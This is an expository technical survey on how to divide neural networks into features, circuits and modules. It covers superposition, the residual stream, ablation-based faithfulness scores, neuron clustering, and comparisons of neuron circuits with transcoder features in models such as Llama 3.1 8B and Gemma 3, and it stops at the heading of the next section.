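# Dividing neural networks into circuits and modules when features overlap and are computed at different depths

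## Features, layers and circuits, and why a network has no obvious parts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from the inside how a trained network arrives at its output. Nobody can follow billions of multiplications, so nearly all of this research starts by dividing the network into parts to study. An ordinary program has parts that its authors wrote and named. A network's designers choose its layers, but training may spread one job across several layers or put several jobs in the same layer. How to divide a network is an open question, and it is hard because networks can represent more things than they have room to keep separate and can do the same piece of work at different depths.

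### The transformer and its running sum

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP handles one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix (a table of weights that turns one vector into another), applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second weight matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. In the original transformer,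 the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it. If $x_0$ is the vector a token starts with, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer $k$ add, then after layer $\ell$ the token's vector is

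$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it with a linear map and writes to it by addition, so even distant layers can interact directly. The product of the matrix with which layer 2 writes and the matrix with which layer 20 reads shows how much of the earlier layer's output the later one uses. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer subtracts it. Space in the stream is limited. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads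 mainly remove what earlier layers wrote.

One could also rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing what the model does. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate, such as the 57th number in the vector, to mean something. Rotating the neurons inside an MLP block would change the computation, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Researchers therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis. This makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, though it may not represent anything clear.

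### Features, circuits and modules

Much of the vocabulary for dividing networks into meaningful parts comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron and proposes that features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Weights connect features into circuits. For example, one neuron in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The window and wheel features, the car neuron and the weights between them form a small circuit that a person can understand by inspecting the network directly.

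Language models also have circuits. In a small transformer with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found a pair of heads that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B C and later A B again, the pair predicts C. A head in the first layer writes into each token's vector which token came just before it. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, needs this information to find an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token, B. It finds C and copies it as the prediction.

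"Feature" is harder to define than these examples suggest. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes whatever a network has discovered and people have not. They settled on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Two methods that are said to recover a network's features may therefore identify different things.

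A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that carries out one behaviour. Its nodes may be whole attention heads, single neurons or features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) let both the nodes and the connections change from one input to the next. A module is defined more strictly, as a part that does much of its computation internally and interacts little with the rest of the network. Many circuits would not qualify as modules, for instance because most of their neurons also belong to a dozen other circuits. A decomposition divides a whole network, or one whole layer, into parts that together account for what it computes, including any computation that is hard to assign to a part.

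### Superposition

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so individual neurons are not always natural parts of a network. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they ruled out that it was detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Such polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Polysemantic neurons may arise when a network spreads a feature over neurons that already detect something else. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs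 seldom appear together.

A case small enough to work by hand shows the mechanism. Take a layer with two dimensions and give it three features to hold. Their directions are three arrows of length one, at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If the features have nonnegative strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the layer holds the vector $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$. The reading for a feature is the dot product of $h$ with that feature's arrow (the sum of the products of matching entries). Each arrow has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others, so the reading for the first feature is $f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3$. The last two terms are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another because their directions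 overlap. Applying a ReLU to each reading sets negative readings to zero.

| Features active at strength 1 | Three readings before the ReLU | Three readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes both errors and recovery is exact. When two are active, each reduces the other's output from one to one half. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can then distinguish the result from that of an input with no active features.

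The harm from sharing dimensions depends on how often features are active together. Suppose three features share two dimensions, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Readings go wrong when two or more are active, which happens on about 0.03 percent of inputs. A layer that represented only two of the features and dropped the third would go wrong whenever the third was active, on 1 percent of inputs. If each feature is instead active on half of all inputs, sharing produces wrong readings on four in seven of the inputs where any feature is active. Shi and colleagues work out the break-even point for a smaller case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is active at strength 1 with probability $p$, sharing gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$, while keeping one feature and reading the other as zero gives $p$.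 Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. This requires the nonlinear step, because without it the best possible reading leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

Suppose the layer's two coordinates are neurons. The first neuron's activation goes up for feature one and down for features two and three. The second does not respond to feature one and moves in opposite directions for the other two. Neither neuron represents a single feature, although the layer represents three separate ones. Some mixing is unavoidable when features outnumber neurons, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

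Training does find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list with a ReLU. One network had five features of unequal importance and a layer with two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Representing one more feature lowers the network's error, but overlap between features raises it. In a purely linear network, this trade-off never favours representing more features than there are dimensions, but when features are rare, a ReLU prevents some of the interference from adding to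 the error. In the terms of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the two opposite pairs are a partial representation, because directions overlap and one feature is still missing, and the pentagon is a full representation, because every feature has a direction.

Real layers have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a layer can hold many features with overlaps much smaller than one half. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that a trained network is a noisy imitation of a much larger, sparser one in which every feature has its own neuron. Much of the search for a network's "true" parts rests on this picture. But Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear how much of their toy model carries over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still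 classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, do not prove it, because they can also arise without any overlap. If two features lie at right angles, one on each of two neurons, and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but rotating back gives each feature its own neuron again. No rotation can do this for all the features in superposition. The arithmetic above also covers only how a layer stores features, and computing with them while they overlap is harder.

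### Why depth does not settle anything

The residual stream also makes it hard to assign a step of a computation to a particular layer. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, responds to prompts asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state. The architecture requires only that a layer that uses the state come after the layer that supplies it. If layer 20 uses the state, the first step could happen in layer 5, with the result staying in the stream until then, or in layer 19. Several layers could also each contribute part of the result. The layers involved could vary between prompts, with the state identified early for a famous city and late for an obscure one. How much trained models do any of this is an empirical question, and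 a method that assumes one layer per step rules out some of these possibilities without testing them.

In cross-layer superposition, several layers each contribute part of a feature or a step of computation. Suppose the direction $s$ represents "Texas" and $u$ is some other direction. Layer 6 adds $0.6s + u$ to the residual stream and layer 9 adds $0.4s - u$, so their contributions sum to $s$. Someone who examines each layer's output separately will find two mixtures of $s$ and $u$, and may well classify them as two features, neither of which is "Texas".

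Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, gave this problem as one reason for studying the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, instead of the output of one of its MLP blocks. The running sum after layer 9 contains the finished feature but doesn't show which layers built it, so someone who wants to know how the model arrives at "Texas" still needs to look at the separate contributions.

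### Removing parts to see what changes

Researchers usually check any proposed part by ablation, which means removing or overwriting it and seeing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero. This is simple, but the part may never be zero in normal use, in which case later layers receive input unlike anything in training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input, drawn at random. Activation patching also takes the value from another input, but one chosen for a specific comparison. For the prompt "The parents", which calls for "are", the other input might be "The parent", which calls for "is", so that the patch changes only what depends on number.

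The choice between activation patching and mean ablation affects the results. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), activation patching gave good scores more easily but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation led to much more complete ones. This is probably because a patch from a closely matched prompt preserves everything the two prompts have in common, so a circuit can score well without including the components that compute it. However, mean ablation can set activations to unnatural values, and it removes variation that the model may rely on.

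To turn ablation into a score one needs a measure $m$ of how well the model does the task. Arora and colleagues use the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every candidate part ablated, and $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, each averaged over a dataset. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

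Completeness uses the same fraction, but with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left running. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 3.7 and the model without the circuit 1.6, then faithfulness is 2.7/3, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.6/3, or 0.2. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ excludes the score that the fully ablated model would get anyway.

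Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the parts outside the circuit, on balance, suppress the right answer. A faithful circuit can also be far from complete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories, and scored them with plain ratios of the probability of the right next word. Fourteen of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only 11 brought the probability down to a fifth or less when ablated. On some prompts the right word kept much of its probability without the circuit, which suggests that redundant pathways lead to the same word and that the extracted circuit is only one of several for that behaviour.

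The meanings of these terms vary between papers. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of a behaviour the identified parts explain, so a higher score is better. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), faithfulness is a distance between the output probabilities of the model and the circuit, so the best score is zero. More importantly, all of these scores compare outputs, and two quite different computations can produce the same output. Faithfulness is more demanding for a whole decomposition, where it means how closely the parts match the network's own computation. A high score on the fraction above is evidence of such a match, but not very strong evidence.

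A faithfulness score also means little without the size of the circuit or decomposition being scored, since the complete network is perfectly faithful to itself. For decompositions, the usual measure of size is L0, the number of parts active on one input. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a given token, and they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Sparser circuits tend to be less faithful, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes, so every method has to trade sparsity against faithfulness.

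### What any division has to decide

Anyone who divides a network therefore makes several choices, often without stating them. They choose whether to divide the activations, which the network produces on a given input, or the weights, which stay the same across inputs. They also choose whether a part may span layers. Confining each part to one layer splits a step that two layers share into two parts, but allowing parts to span layers can join things that are separate in the network. They need to define "simple" too, because having few parts active on each input (low L0), having few parts overall and being easy to describe in words can favour different divisions of the same network. Finally, they choose a test, which might require only that the output be preserved under ablation, or might also require that the internal steps match and that a second run of the method find the same parts.

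Researchers have answered these questions in four main ways. Some hold that the network's own neurons, alone or in groups, are good enough parts, and that they looked worse in earlier studies because researchers measured in the wrong place or used weak tools. Others train a wider, sparse dictionary on the activations of one or more layers and take the learned features as the parts. A third group splits the weights themselves into pieces that add up to the original network, with only a few pieces mattering on any one input. Others doubt that there is a single right answer, because several different divisions can fit the same network equally well.

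## The case for the network's own neurons and groups of neurons

The simplest way to divide a network is to keep the units it already has. In an MLP layer these are the neurons, which form a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so each neuron's output depends only on its own input. For example, if two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the first coordinate is the sum of the two values divided by √2, which is 0 before the ReLU and about 0.71 after it. If both neurons had received 0, this coordinate would have been 0 both before and after the ReLU. Its output therefore depends on more than its own input.

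Neurons also account for everything the layer computes. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, then, apart from any constant bias, the layer's output is exactly

$$m = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

A learned dictionary only approximates this sum. Whatever it misses becomes an error term, which a circuit must either include as an unexplained node or leave out. Researchers also have to train the dictionary and choose its width and sparsity, whereas everyone who studies a given model starts from the same neurons. Arora and colleagues think it prudent to explore the neuron basis fully before assuming anything about the geometry of the true features. They also complain that recent circuit research hasn't compared dictionaries with neurons, and that nobody therefore knows how much dictionaries improve on them.

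### Modules as clusters of neurons

An older form of this view looks for modules in the weights alone, without running the network on any input. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Every neuron is a vertex, and an edge joins each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. The edge weight $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$. The degree of a neuron is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume of a set of neurons, $\text{vol}(X)$, is the sum of their degrees. $W(X, \bar X)$ is the total weight of the edges that lead out of the set. The normalised cut of a partition into $k$ clusters is then

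$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

In a small example, neurons A and B are in one layer and C and D are in the next. The weights are 3 between A and C and between B and D, and 1 between A and D and between B and C, so every neuron has degree 4. The clusters {A, C} and {B, D} each have a volume of 8 and an outgoing weight of 2, which gives an n-cut of 2/8 + 2/8, or ½. Pairing A with D and B with C gives 1½. The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of clusters. It is then the probability that an edge leads out of its cluster, if one picks a cluster at random, then a neuron in it in proportion to degree, and then one of that neuron's edges in proportion to weight. This probability is ¼ for the clusters {A, C} and {B, D}.

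Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering, as in their earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the neurons' degrees. The method computes the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D - A)$, and takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron, so every neuron gets $k$ coordinates. Neurons with strong connections to each other tend to have similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups neurons whose coordinates are close.

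Any uneven set of weights will show some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. They trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and pruned away 90 percent of the weights. With seven clusters, all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffled versions, with a mean of 4.22 against 4.71 for the shuffled networks. Six published image classifiers, including versions of VGG and ResNet, also had a lower n-cut than 99 of 100 shuffles, but mid-sized convolutional networks mostly did not unless they were trained with dropout and then pruned. The clusters are statistically real but poorly separated. An n-cut of 4.22 across seven clusters means that 60 percent of the edge weight at a typical cluster leads out of it, against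 67 percent after shuffling.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured how separate clusters of neurons are within single weight matrices. Their score $C$ is the share of the squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster, and $k$ random clusters would score about $1/k$. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.24 with four clusters, where chance is 0.25.

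They then trained networks to be modular by minimising $\mathcal{L}_{CE} - \lambda C$, the usual prediction loss minus a reward for clusterability. Starting from clusters found in an existing network gave no lasting advantage, so they defined the clusters as equal blocks of neighbouring neurons and let training determine what each block did. Two epochs of fine-tuning (two passes through the data) raised Pythia-70m's clusterability from 0.24 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10, clusters came to specialise in particular classes. For example, one cluster was enough to recognise deer, and the network failed to recognise them without it. Circuits for single classes had on average 61 percent more parameters in an ordinary network than in the modular one. In language-model tests with four clusters, about 30 percent of an ordinarily fine-tuned model's correct predictions needed more than one cluster, compared with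 about 1 percent for the modular model.

Small networks can therefore be highly modular with little loss in performance. This does not support clustering networks that were not trained to be modular, and the low scores before fine-tuning are evidence against it. In the language models, the reward covered only MLP matrices, so clusters could still interact through attention and the residual stream.

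A more basic problem is that a partition puts each neuron in exactly one cluster. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 carry out one behaviour and neurons 3, 4 and 5 another. Whichever cluster gets neuron 3, the other lacks a neuron it needs, and ablating the cluster with neuron 3 damages both behaviours. Merging the clusters keeps each behaviour's neurons together but loses the distinction between the behaviours. If most neurons serve several circuits, repeated merging leaves one large cluster.

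*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) defines three levels of modularity. Unit-level modularity requires different computations to use disjoint sets of neurons. Orthogonal modularity requires only that some rotation of the activations reveal independent subspaces, and linear modularity also permits stretching and shearing within a bound. Vision and language models that lacked unit-level modularity often had clear modules in subspaces. For example, ablating subspaces separated syntax from semantics, although both used overlapping populations of neurons. This is evidence against dividing networks into disjoint clusters of neurons, but weaker evidence against using neurons as units, because circuits can share neurons. Much recent research on neurons therefore no longer tries to partition the network, but instead looks for the neurons that matter to one behaviour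 at a time.

### Small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues changed both where to measure neurons and how to rank them. Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four sentence templates. Some templates put a distracting noun between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the correct next word is "have". For each template, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts, kept the top ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs with everything else mean-ablated. They counted a neuron separately at each token position.

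Earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs, the 4,096 numbers that a layer adds to the residual stream, as the "neurons". Each of these numbers mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons, and the coordinates have no privileged status. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP activations, the 14,336 numbers after the nonlinear function. Circuits became about 100 times smaller for the same performance, which closed most of the gap with sparse autoencoders. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

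The rest of the gap came from the ranking. Ablating neurons one at a time would take a separate run for each of the model's 458,752 neurons. Using gradients takes much less compute, because a single backward pass estimates how much a small change in each activation would change the output. But the model is nonlinear, so a gradient at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. It needed ten backward passes here and tends to be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a rule called RelP.

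To follow the rule one needs to know that Llama's neurons are slightly more complicated than ReLU neurons. Each has two input directions, a gate and an "up" direction. If $g$ and $u$ are the dot products of these directions with the layer's input $x$, the activation is $a = s\,g\,u$, where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $g$. RelP then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides its input, and the factor $s$ in every neuron.
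2. Treat all of these as constants. The output on this prompt stays the same, and the only nonlinear step left is the product of $g$ and $u$ in each neuron.
3. Halve the gradient wherever it passes through such a product.
4. Make one backward pass, and multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activation on the prompt and on the counterfactual prompt.

In symbols, with $v(x)$ for the neuron's activation on the original prompt and $v(x')$ for its activation on the counterfactual, the score is

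$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $m$ is the measure of how well the model does the task and the gradient comes from the simplified model. The halving prevents double counting. Let $s = 1$, $g = 3x$ and $u = 2x$, so that $a = 6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the activation is 6, but the gradient times the input is 12, because $x$ acts through both factors. Halving gives 6 again. Without this step, a path's score would double at every MLP layer it crossed.

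RelP only ranks the neurons, and the ablation test uses the unmodified model. Circuits of about 200 neurons reached almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits of sparse autoencoder latents of similar size. This is strong evidence that neuron circuits can be small, but they are not necessarily simple. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed roughly 100,000 connections to pass 80 percent faithfulness.

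The analysis also largely leaves out attention. Only MLP activations could be removed from these circuits, so the attention blocks kept running, and freezing the attention weights hides any effect a neuron has on which tokens a head attends to. Attention heads are also units that the architecture supplies, but several heads can share one job, and nothing inside a head singles out individual coordinates the way the nonlinearity in an MLP singles out neurons.

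The city-state-capital questions show more clearly what a neuron circuit looks like. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5 percent of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top prediction in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states. In a majority of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

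The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. This agreement across methods and models is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. The interventions are better evidence than the labels because they show that these neurons influence the intermediate steps, although they don't rule out a role for the other 234.

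### Groups of neurons that work together

Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and they call for principled ways to group them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) groups neurons in the same model. The researchers ran gradient-based attribution on ten million prompts, linked neurons that repeatedly mattered together, and searched the resulting graph for communities at several levels of detail. Unlike Filan and colleagues' graph, which is based only on connection strengths, this one reflects what neurons do on real inputs.

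One community has six neurons in six different layers, which together promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions considerably, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and zero means no change. Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers instead, except for four that are always on, gave a median divergence of only 0.053. So a handful of neurons can be both necessary and nearly sufficient for a behaviour, even when they are spread across several layers.

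Neurons that are always on fit badly into any such scheme. Arora and colleagues found 12, each in a different layer, that appeared in their circuits on every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons seemed to carry no information about the task. But the "an" community works in isolation only with four such always-on neurons. These neurons seem to be shared between modules rather than part of any one.

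Broader groupings are harder to assess. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, into 10, 15 or 20 modules, which language models then label from the texts that activate them most. The 10-module version has one module for writing, while the 20-module version has separate ones for creative, formal and professional writing. Modules for linguistics and translation often lie at the boundaries between others, which again suggests shared capabilities. The researchers chose the number of modules, so the result doesn't show how many the model has. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from tasks instead and compares the sets of neurons that matter for each. The overlaps group the tasks into four cognitive domains. Tasks might share neurons simply because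 their prompts are similar, so the researchers repeated the analysis using prompt similarity and checked 1,035 pairs of tasks for a link that it did not explain. They concluded that wording did not drive the grouping. The overlap shows that related tasks use many of the same neurons, but not that the groups work independently.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A different argument for neurons comes from examining the dictionaries meant to replace them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 published transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Transcoders are wide, sparse substitutes for MLP layers. Each transcoder feature has an encoder, the input direction it responds to, and a decoder, the direction it writes to the residual stream.

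A neuron has such directions too, but its positive and negative activations can represent different things. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation of one neuron in layer 30 goes up for the English pronoun "it" and down for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split every neuron by sign. For strong activations, the neuron's effective encoder is close to the sum or the difference of its "up" and gate directions, depending on the sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a visibly separate cluster, so the cutoff is not entirely arbitrary.

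Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other features. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58 percent of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83 percent in the 27-billion one. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, their share over the whole second half of each model ranged from 14 to 59 percent and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is lower in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, it starts near zero and passes 50 percent only around the middle of the model. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them poor targets for a transcoder to copy, but the share there also depends on how the transcoder is initialized and trained.

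Shabalin and Piotrowski offer three further reasons to think that neuron features are the part of the dictionary that reflects the network, even though transcoders might copy neurons only because copying is easy. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the random seed, and looked for features with a close match in the other run. First, with a dictionary of 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Second, with a million features, only 22,000 had a match, not many more than the 20,480 units that the layer's own neurons provide when split by sign. Third, the other features in these transcoders stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, as if training had put little pressure on them to move.

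Both findings come from TopK transcoders, a common design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. JumpReLU transcoders, which instead give every feature its own learned threshold, produced different results. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 had a match in a second run, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of its stable features therefore matched no single neuron, so the claim that only neuron features are stable does not hold for transcoders in general. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for what these other stable features are. Most of the active features in a JumpReLU transcoder also moved well away from their starting directions.

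The remaining reason comes from comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output, and a transcoder that computes the way the layer does should have a similar one. In the same Gemma layer, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. It was still about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 with the other features alone. The test somewhat favours neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. It also covers only small changes to the input. Still, if the other features captured real computation in this layer, they should have raised the similarity.

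Large interventions are harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski revisited base-10 addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which Feucht and colleagues had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting those neurons to zero lowered accuracy from about 94 to 24 percent. In one transcoder for that layer, 87 features write to the same small subspace as the 28 neurons, and removing all of them lowered accuracy to 31 percent. Of these features, 63 closely resemble neurons and 24 do not. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. Yet removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75 percent, compared with 31 percent when all 87 were removed. The 24 evidently affect accuracy once the 63 are gone, which would not be expected if they were artifacts.

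Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with the simplest neuron-based substitute, which keeps only the 50 or so most active neurons of a layer on each token. They scored the substitutes on reconstruction error, which is the share of the variance in the layer's output that a substitute misses, and on KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token predictions with and without the substitute. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first did badly on both, and their reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average output. Adding one trained linear map after the layer brought their KL divergence below that of the transcoders, a result that held across models, but their reconstruction error stayed substantially higher.

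So part of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently makes little difference to the model's predictions. But the comparison does not fully support the claim that neurons need no training, because the linear map was trained for 10,000 steps, partly to lower the KL divergence itself. The transcoders had no such map. Pruning neurons to make them sparse also brings back an error, so they lose the exactness that was their main advantage.

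### Weak activations and rare concepts

The standard objection to neurons is that they are polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this depends heavily on how strongly a neuron fires. They showed a language model ten text excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and asked it to assign a new excerpt to the right unit. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. A description based on a neuron's top examples may therefore fit those examples but be wrong for most of the text that activates the neuron.

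A neuron can do well on tests of whether it detects a concept even if it mainly responds to something else. On a standard set of 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single transcoder feature in every model that Shabalin and Piotrowski tried. The exceptions were consistently tasks about bigrams, which are pairs of words such as "social security". They then tested 1,500 common bigrams in Gemma 3 4B, and neurons still scored well at telling texts with a given bigram from texts without it. But the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the bigram in 75.6 percent of cases for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Someone could likewise choose the right neurons for a circuit and still misunderstand what they represent.

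The advantage of transcoders here varies a lot. On Qwen 3 4B, their rate was 21.7 percent with a training method that encourages features at several levels of detail, and 2.6 percent without it. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B reached 20.1 percent. That model is a mixture of experts, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token. Perhaps neurons become more specific when a model has enough of them.

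Even a common concept may lack its own neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no dedicated "red" neuron. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons isolate the colour. In this example, the natural part is a combination of neurons, which a list of individual neurons would obscure.

*Sparse Transformer* shows how such mixtures arise in a more controlled setting. Its five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but allows only eight to fire on each token. To score the neurons, the researchers had a language model describe what activates each one and then use the description to predict whether it fires on new text. The neurons scored 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary model that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, and one with equally wide layers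 scored 0.667, so the gain came mostly from sparsity. The researchers then trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in this compressed copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons, so none matched any one of the clear neurons that existed before compression.

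## The case for learned features, within and across layers

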